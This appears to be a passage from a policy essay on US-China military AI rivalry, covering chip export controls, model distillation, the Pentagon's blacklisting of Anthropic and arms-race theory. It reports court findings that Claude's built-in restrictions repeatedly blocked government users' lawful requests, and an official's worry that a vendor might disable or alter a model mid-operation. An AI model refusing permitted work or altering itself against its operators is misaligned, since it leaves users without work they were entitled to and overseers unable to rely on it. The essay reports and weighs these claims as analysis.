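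The exporter has to certify that China will receive no more than half as many of a given chip as American customers have, and that the sales will not delay any American order. Military buyers remain excluded. Chinese customers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. These conditions could stop an open sale to the PLA, but not stop it from downloading a model that a civilian company has trained on the chips and released.

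China then imposed limits of its own. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first substantial deliveries came in August, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October and then stopped (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Nvidia's interim chief executive did not explain why.

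AsiaOne also carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That estimate looks too high unless most of the sales had yet to appear in Nvidia's accounts. At about $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. A second claim, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, fits the sales figure much better.

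Washington has also moved to limit Chinese companies' indirect access to American chips. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the older rules covered only the physical chips. A new rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their users. It also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule took effect at once, but companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

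The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added that he could see both sides. The administration describes AI as a race, but it has sometimes put trade with China ahead of denying it chips.

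Congress may reduce that discretion. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that lawmakers were on course to pass three export control bills as part of the annual defence policy bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would turn an existing policy into law but, as described, would not affect the older H200.

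### How American chips reach the PLA

The congressional commission found that the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that the PLA wants them, but not that it received many.

There is stronger evidence that the PLA wants models trained on such chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. The PLA later asked suppliers for DeepSeek's models by name.

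V3 also shows how few chips a military user may need. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, or eight weeks with all its H800s running. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Its 671 billion adjustable numbers take up roughly 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one server could run the model for a small office. The PLA would need many more servers to serve thousands of users or to train a leading model of its own.

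### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without the chips that trained them. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The developer writes thousands of questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Training software then adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce each successive word of those answers. After many repetitions, the student tends to answer similar questions as the teacher would. The developer needs only the kind of access a paying customer has, without seeing the teacher's inner workings.

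Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes chip controls insufficient to preserve an American lead. He cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, against $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. This comparison overstates the savings, because the experiment started with Llama, which Meta had already paid to train. The $600 covered only the answers from an OpenAI model and some further training. Distillation can be a cheap way to improve a model, but someone still has to train a good one first.

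Distillation is happening on a large scale. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and supports strict chip controls. Three months later a PLA notice named all three companies' models. Some of Claude's capabilities may therefore have reached the PLA in a form that no American company can switch off.

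Nobody has shown how much of China's progress is due to copying. Elbaum points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. But Chinese researchers have also made advances of their own, and votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of military usefulness. A model trained on another model's answers is also usually weakest on subjects its developer asked few questions about. Commercial models can provide little information about the sonar signatures of American submarines, so the PLA needs its own data for tasks like that.

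### Does denial buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced chips are the hardest part of AI for China to replace. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council, defends the controls in his June 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, as important to America's military and economic advantages. On this view, the United States can stay ahead without taking reckless risks as long as Chinese companies are short of chips. With a two-year lead, the Pentagon could spend six months testing a targeting tool, a delay that would look dangerous if the lead were only three months.

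Chinese policy gives this argument some support. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that when Beijing allowed limited purchases of the H200 in July, analysts said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in its AI industry. There would have been no bottleneck if Chinese chips had been good and plentiful enough.

Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own industry faster. The best-known critic is Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, whose company has billions of dollars in sales at stake. He argues that American companies should compete in China so that its developers keep relying on American technology. He also told CNN in July 2025 that the PLA would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. However, the PLA has reportedly sought Nvidia chips, which counts against that claim.

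Washington offered China the H200, a powerful chip, but Beijing held back most of the imports to protect its own manufacturers. By August Chinese chips dominated the home market, according to James. This suggests that selling China more chips would not restore the dependence Huang hopes for. It also fits the critics' warning that the threat of being cut off has made Beijing determined to manage without American suppliers. But China had wanted self-sufficiency in chips since well before 2022, so the controls can only have hastened an existing policy.

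The critics have a stronger argument when they say that many military uses need few advanced chips. A model that recognises ships is far smaller than a leading language model, and a drone has to use a small processor that draws little power. The export rules target the large chips in data centres. They could make it harder for the PLA to train large models for planning, run huge simulations or serve language models to a whole command, but they would do little to stop it putting a camera and a recognition model on a cheap drone.

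The controls also work slowly. A shortage of chips today affects the models that Chinese companies release next year, and the PLA then has to adapt and test those models and train people to use them. If China attacked Taiwan in 2027, its forces would fight mostly with equipment and software they already have or will soon receive. The controls are more likely to matter in a war in the 2030s, if Chinese chipmakers have not caught up by then.

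Any time gained reduces the danger of haste only if American officials use it to test their systems more carefully, and they have shown little sign of doing so. More than three years after the controls took effect, Hegseth still concluded in his strategy that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Elbaum, who thinks distillation is eroding the American lead, wants the Pentagon to get new models before the public does and adapt them quickly for combat, with automated safety checks. Officials want to use the lead quickly, whether they are confident in it or fear it is shrinking.

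## Has rivalry with China changed what technology companies will do for the military?

American technology companies will do far more for the military than they would in 2018, partly because of rivalry with China. The rivalry gave executives a patriotic argument for work that many of them also wanted for commercial reasons. But it has not settled who decides how the military may use their products. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, a leading AI developer, over that question. Neither President Trump nor Defence Secretary Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban.

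### Why the Pentagon buys its AI

The US government controlled nuclear weapons, the most important new military technology of the early Cold War, but private companies own the best AI models. Training one takes huge data centres and researchers who can earn far more in industry than in government. Developers recover the cost by selling the same model to millions of customers. The Pentagon can pay for a special version but could not easily build an equivalent itself.

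Project Maven got its recognition models from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Manson told The Wire China that the work was a step toward a big Pentagon cloud computing contract for them. A company with plenty of other customers can turn the Pentagon down, as Google did.

### Google's small contract

Google joined Maven in 2017, under a contract that its executives told staff was worth about $9 million. Reporters later obtained internal emails about the contract possibly growing to as much as $250 million a year. In 2018, more than 3,000 employees declared in a signed letter that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

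American officials soon accused Google of refusing to help the US military while helping China's. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military", and added that the benefit might be direct. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017 and had been developing a censored search engine for the Chinese market.

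Dunford did not name anything the PLA had received from Google. Four months later Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and knew of no worrying work for the Chinese government. The PLA could read Google's published research whether it came from Beijing or California. Engineers trained at the centre might later have joined PLA suppliers, which is a more plausible benefit but very hard to measure. The charge was also unfair to the staff who had protested, because about 1,400 employees also signed a letter about the censored search engine, which Google abandoned.

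Maven continued after Google left. Manson found that a start-up called Xnor.ai kept Google's algorithms running until Apple bought the start-up and ended the work. Palantir, which had shown little interest in AI, took Google's place, and people told Manson that Palantir owes its success at the Pentagon to Maven.

### From protest to contracts

OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules in January 2024. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Meta's Llama model, and within days Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI.

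Manson attributes much of this change to friction between the United States and China, and to an effort by the military and Congress to present defence work as the patriotic choice. Meta's timing fits her account. But American officials were already warning about China in 2018, when Google left Maven, so the rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. Since then Russia has invaded Ukraine, the contracts have grown, and developers have needed more revenue to pay for larger models. Executives who want contracts also have good reason to cite China rather than money as their motive.

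Companies have reduced conflict with their staff by setting up separate units for government work and hiring veterans for them, but protests continue. Hundreds of Google workers, some from its DeepMind laboratory, recently urged the company to keep its AI out of classified defence work. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a direct competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

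### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic willingly supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, which had used them since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

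In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In his "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

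Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

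The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even on work outside defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

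### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: let the label stand for the time being |
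| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Officials' motive, according to the judges | To punish public criticism | To secure a contract term they thought essential |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. Michael had made the government's case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what users type. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. They relied instead on a loss of trust in the company, which Michael had blamed largely on its statements to the press.

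The majority in Washington gave more weight to how Claude had behaved in use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the judges' finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. In Lin's account, such incidents look minor. One involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned a military use to a software supplier, but Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

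At a hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a sound reason for caution with any large language model, including those that have replaced Claude, so it does not explain why the Pentagon labelled only Anthropic a risk. Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" is a better explanation, but a disagreement over terms is very different from sabotage.

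### The July letter and its reversal

In mid-July the Air Force sent a letter to many of the largest military contractors. It gave them until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. The letter came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which relayed reporting by Breaking Defense. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now.

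The same article reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. It is not publicly known whether these arguments caused the reversal.

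Suspending the letter did not end the ban. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed it in early September despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A week later, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the Maven Smart System had switched months before. He expected to finish the move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

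On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The label under the 2018 law remains in force, although Lin has set the other one aside. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on military networks, because Lin accepts that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

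### Would the limits help China, or would the ban?

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders cannot base plans on a supplier that might object. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, at a December 2025 meeting, expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable in a war over Taiwan. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. That control would rest with Anthropic's executives, who, unlike elected officials, cannot be voted out.

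Anthropic's best argument is that its engineers know better than the Pentagon where Claude fails. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous warfare as a judgment about the model, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine for a certain load. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because the company's objection there was partly moral. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which weakens the claim that Anthropic was holding the military hostage and makes the ban on its dealings with contractors hard to justify.

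The limits would probably have helped China very little. Surveillance of Americans has almost nothing to do with a war over Taiwan. Autonomous weapons matter much more, but a drone recognises ships with a small vision model, not a large language model like Claude. Drones may come to use language models too. In January the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for drone swarms that obey spoken commands, and Manson reports that many developers of language models entered. If all of them adopted Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, it could hold back some American weapons. But Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they had never raised such concerns.

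The ban could have done more harm, at least in cyber operations. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". American experts think China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models, so losing the best tool for finding software flaws would have mattered. But the NSA was exempt and never gave up Mythos. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's products endanger national security.

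For other work, the Pentagon had good substitutes. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had written the memo that justified the ban, so he was unlikely to call the change a failure, but the Pentagon was replacing one leading American model with others. He also admitted that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers makes American forces less vulnerable to any one company's refusal or failure.

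The measures against Anthropic could make other companies more reluctant to take on defence work in the longer term. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A start-up with a useful product might reasonably conclude that selling to the Pentagon is not worth the risk.

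### How freely can the PLA use Chinese companies?

Chinese companies are much less free than American ones to refuse military work publicly. A 2017 law requires them to assist state intelligence work, and many large private companies have Communist Party committees. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, shortly after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. No Chinese AI developer is known to have sued the PLA or publicly disputed contract terms with it.

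Military-civil fusion still does not give the PLA all the access to civilian technology that its name suggests, but the PLA can use an open-weight model even if the developer's licence forbids it. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that forbade military use, and only later switched to one without that condition. DeepSeek probably would not have enforced the ban against the PLA. Meta's licence for Llama had a similar clause, which did not stop researchers linked to the PLA from using the model.

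The PLA can get a company's model more easily than the help of its engineers. It needs them to connect the model to a classified network, train it on sonar recordings and fix it when it fails. The PLA advertises and pays for this kind of work, as its thousands of notices to suppliers show, and a company can quietly decline to bid. Companies that sell abroad have a reason to decline, because Washington can cut them off from American technology. In January 2025, it placed Zhipu under export restrictions for helping the PLA modernise. In a war, Beijing would probably care much less about a company's foreign sales and could make far more use of its legal powers.

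The US government can also coerce companies, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. But Anthropic could publish its objections, win in one court, and keep selling to the NSA while it fought the Pentagon in another court. A Chinese developer could not count on any of this, so the PLA can expect fewer open refusals. It may also get fewer warnings, because a supplier that is afraid to refuse an order may be just as afraid to admit that its model is not ready.

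## Is this an arms race?

The United States and China are competing in military AI, but the public evidence does not establish an arms race in the strict sense. Each government cites the other when it seeks funding, and each has made some purchases in response to the other. It is much harder to show that either is moving faster than it would have alone, because the war in Ukraine and the commercial AI boom have also pushed both militaries toward AI. The belief that there is a race still matters, because a government that overestimates its rival may start one.

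### A strict definition

Two rivals are in an arms race when each builds weapons because the other does, and builds them faster than it otherwise would. In 1909, for example, the British government ordered eight new battleships instead of the four that some ministers wanted, because the Admiralty believed that Germany was secretly speeding up its own programme. By contrast, two countries that buy similar drones because both have watched the same war are modernising in parallel, and neither would slow down if the other stopped.

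In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace defined arms races by how fast military spending grows. Scharre (2021) explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and sometimes reaches 20 to 25. Wallace counted only growth that came from the rivalry itself and happened in both countries at once. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

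A country can also race by improving its weapons, without necessarily spending much more. In 1958, Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, distinguished races in quality from races in quantity. The distinction fits AI because better software could make the same number of missiles more dangerous.

### The security dilemma

In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis gave the standard account of how two cautious governments can end up arming against each other. He defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose the Pentagon improves its software for finding Chinese ships, purely to stop a landing on Taiwan. The same software would find destroyers off Shanghai, and Chinese planners cannot know what the Pentagon intends to do with it, so they buy jammers and anti-satellite weapons. That makes American forces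 less safe, and the Pentagon asks Congress for more money.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a recognition model works the same way for an attacker and a defender. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence is unsettled. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks in Ukraine ruinously expensive, which favours the defender.

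Arming can leave both sides worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French research. Both armies suffered from it, and neither gained much. But a state sometimes arms in order to make its rival less secure. Charles Glaser, who studies arms races, notes that this can strengthen deterrence, so arming may be sensible even if the rival responds. The security dilemma also assumes that both governments only want to be safe. China wants Taiwan, so some of the conflict would remain even if each side understood the other perfectly.

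A simple game shows why it matters what each government wants. Suppose each can either build or restrain itself, for instance by not fielding autonomous weapons. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. T is the payoff from building while the other side restrains itself.

| | China restrains itself | China builds |
|---|---|---|
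| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| United States builds | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T, the payoff for building while the other country holds back, is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by building whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China builds. China faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each government would gain by breaking its own.

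If T is 2, both governments like mutual restraint best, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Each would hold back if confident that the other would, and build if it expected the other to build. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a government thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. If holding back alone were worth −5 instead of 0, because it could mean losing a war over Taiwan, that likelihood would have to exceed 86 per cent.

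If the rivalry is a stag hunt, inspections that reassured both sides could be enough to stop the buildup. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, someone would also have to punish cheating. It is hard to know which game Washington and Beijing are playing, because that depends on how much each believes it would gain by building military AI while the other held back. An official who thinks AI would decide a war over Taiwan would expect a large gain, while one who expects the other side to copy any advance within months would expect a smaller one. Software is also difficult to inspect, so the two governments might fail to trust each other even if both would prefer restraint.

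### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Let x be one country's stock of arms and y its rival's. The stocks change at these rates:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The term g covers everything else that makes a country arm, such as old grievances, ambition or pressure from its own industry.

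If a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 1 for both countries, their stocks stop changing when 0.3x − 0.5x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 5. If neither country reacted to the other, k would be zero and each would settle at 2. Reaction therefore accounts for three of each country's five units.

If each country overestimates the other's arms by half, it reacts to 1.5y instead of y. This has the same effect as raising k to 0.45, and both arsenals settle at 20. The 50 per cent error quadruples the arsenals because each country reacts to arms that the other built in response to the same error. If only one country makes the mistake, it settles at about 8.3 and its rival at about 7.0. Once k exceeds a, both arsenals grow without limit.

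The next table follows both countries from a start at zero, with time in years.

| Estimate of the rival's arms | k | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Half as much again | 0.45 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 20 |
| Double | 0.6 | 3.5 | 63.9 | No limit |

After three years the paths are still close together, so an observer with rough data could easily mistake one for another. American and Chinese military AI programmes are roughly a decade old, and nobody has a reliable measure of x for either country.

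Richardson's equations assume that governments react mechanically to each other, without bargaining, planning ahead or correcting bad intelligence. They also assume that each government has one rival and one kind of weapon, and that no invention makes existing weapons obsolete. AI is hard to represent in x, the size of a country's arms stock, because an armed force can copy a finished model at almost no cost. The equations are more useful for thinking about the effect of mistaken estimates than for forecasting.

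### Who reacted to whom?

Kania, the PLA specialist, concluded in 2017 that the PLA's careful study of American initiatives, notably the Third Offset, had influenced its early thinking about AI. After Robert Work's memo of that April, Chinese military writers also took up the phrase "algorithmic warfare", which is part of the Maven team's formal name.

In April 2026, a PLA Daily commentary discussed the American use of AI in the war with Iran. According to Liu, it described the campaign as the first in which AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. The commentator thought the war had "practically demonstrated and validated" the technology, and wanted the PLA to concentrate on tools that track an enemy in real time and predict its intentions. The commentary cited American success as a reason for China to speed up, which is a reaction,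 at least in argument. But the PLA had been asking suppliers for targeting and tracking tools since at least 2023, and a newspaper commentary does not show that China changed its spending.

American officials cite China just as readily. In 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, said that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who ran the Air Force's purchasing, warned of a "digital arms race with China". Probasco and colleagues concluded from the PLA's notices that the United States should speed up, much as the PLA Daily concluded from Iran that China should.

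Some of the programmes respond to the rival's forces and have little to do with its AI. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to the PLA's greater numbers. The PLA would want AI for hunting American submarines even if those submarines had no AI aboard. In both cases one side is reacting to the other, but the rivalry is much older than AI, and neither side could end it by giving up AI.

The American chip controls look more like an exchange over AI itself, since Beijing responded by pressing its companies harder to use Chinese chips. But the controls were an attempt to hold China back, so they do not quite fit a definition of an arms race as a competition to build.

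Evidence about pace is the hardest to find. The best evidence would be a record of officials deciding to enlarge a programme or bring it forward after learning of a particular rival system. Classified files may contain such records. Speeches to legislators and newspaper commentaries are weaker evidence, because the people who write them usually want more money or effort whatever the rival is doing.

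### Ukraine, commercial AI and budgets

Wars elsewhere explain much of the recent interest in military AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and that Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia modules for recognising targets in the last part of their flight. They think such wars almost certainly speed up the technology's development and spread. They are much less sure that this contributes to a race between great powers, and say the competition may be "just parallel modernization".

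American documents mix these motives. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) begins with the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East and then turns to China's industrial effort. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among four adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also criticizes the armed forces for being slow to apply "lessons from modern battlefields". Such a text doesn't show how much of the money is meant to counter China.

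Civilian technology has had a similar effect on both countries. Kania traced much of the PLA's early excitement to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built without military involvement, beat a champion at the board game Go. Companies later built language models for ordinary customers, and both militaries soon wanted them for office work. In Richardson's equations, influences like these belong in g. Doubling g on both sides doubles both stocks even if k is zero, so the fact that two arsenals grow together doesn't prove that either country is reacting to the other.

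Budget politics can exaggerate the appearance of a race. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that declarations of an arms race are usually political rhetoric, often meant to press for more spending. But budgets also hold back real programmes. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without extra money from Congress the Pentagon would have to decide how many "exquisite weapons" it was willing to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The services that operate the aircraft and ships have reasons unrelated to China to resist that trade.

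That same month President Trump signed two directives calling for faster adoption of AI, one of them for the national security agencies. The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) found nothing in the request specifically for the AI software the president wanted. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The war with Iran had also drained the operating accounts from which military headquarters buy most such software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to those headquarters, so he has an interest in seeing it funded. Even so, if the government had put an AI race with China first, it would probably have funded the software.

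### Is the spending large enough?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known case against the term "arms race". He accepted that the United States and China were rivals of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depended on each other, but he thought spending on military AI was far too small to count as an arms race. An outside estimate for the 2020 financial year put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said the share was still only about 1 per cent. He prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the military that learns to use the technology best gains the advantage.

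AI's small share of the military budget is weaker evidence against an arms race than it looks. Wallace's test concerns growth in total military spending, and a small item can grow very fast. Software also costs much less than ships and aircraft, and one per cent of the Pentagon's budget is more than many countries spend on their armed forces.

The request for 2027 shows what looks like the abnormal growth that Wallace had in mind, but some of it is bookkeeping. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the total at $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before. The amount for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group rose more than 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, partly because the request gathers all spending on unmanned systems under one heading, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site. Even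 the full $54.6 billion would be less than 4 per cent of the total, and much of it would go on airframes, training and maintenance.

Congress may never approve most of that money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bulk of it depended on reconciliation, the special budget procedure that Hegseth was still counting on in October. On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that he expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion.

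A total of $1 trillion would be slightly below the previous year's total of about $1.06 trillion, calculated from Bloomberg Government's figures. But the Senate committee complains that the previous year's growth came from one-off money. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials proposed a 22.6 per cent rise in general defence funding, excluding the special items. American growth for 2027 could therefore be far above Wallace's threshold or below zero, depending on what Congress passes and which funding one counts.

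Wallace's test also requires abnormal growth in Chinese military spending at the same time. Beijing's announced defence budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year. Foreign analysts think the true total is much higher, though that alone does not mean it is growing faster. In the early 2010s the Chinese budget grew at double-digit rates while the American one shrank. The two countries' years of fast growth have mostly not coincided, which counts against a spiral, although one country may react to the other after a delay.

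Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race". His main worry is a race in speed, in which each military hands more decisions to machines to keep up with the other. Work once asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Such a race could happen without unusual growth in spending, so a test based on budgets would not detect it.

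### The race to superintelligence

Much of the public talk about an "AI race" concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind this race the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, so a small lead would widen until nobody could catch up. They think the leader could then develop weapons that would disable any opponent's defences at little cost. Anyone who believes this will put an enormous value on T, the payoff from building while the other side holds back.

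The competition in military AI has no endpoint at which one side wins. A better tool for recognising ships, for example, helps in some battles until the other side copies it or learns to fool it.

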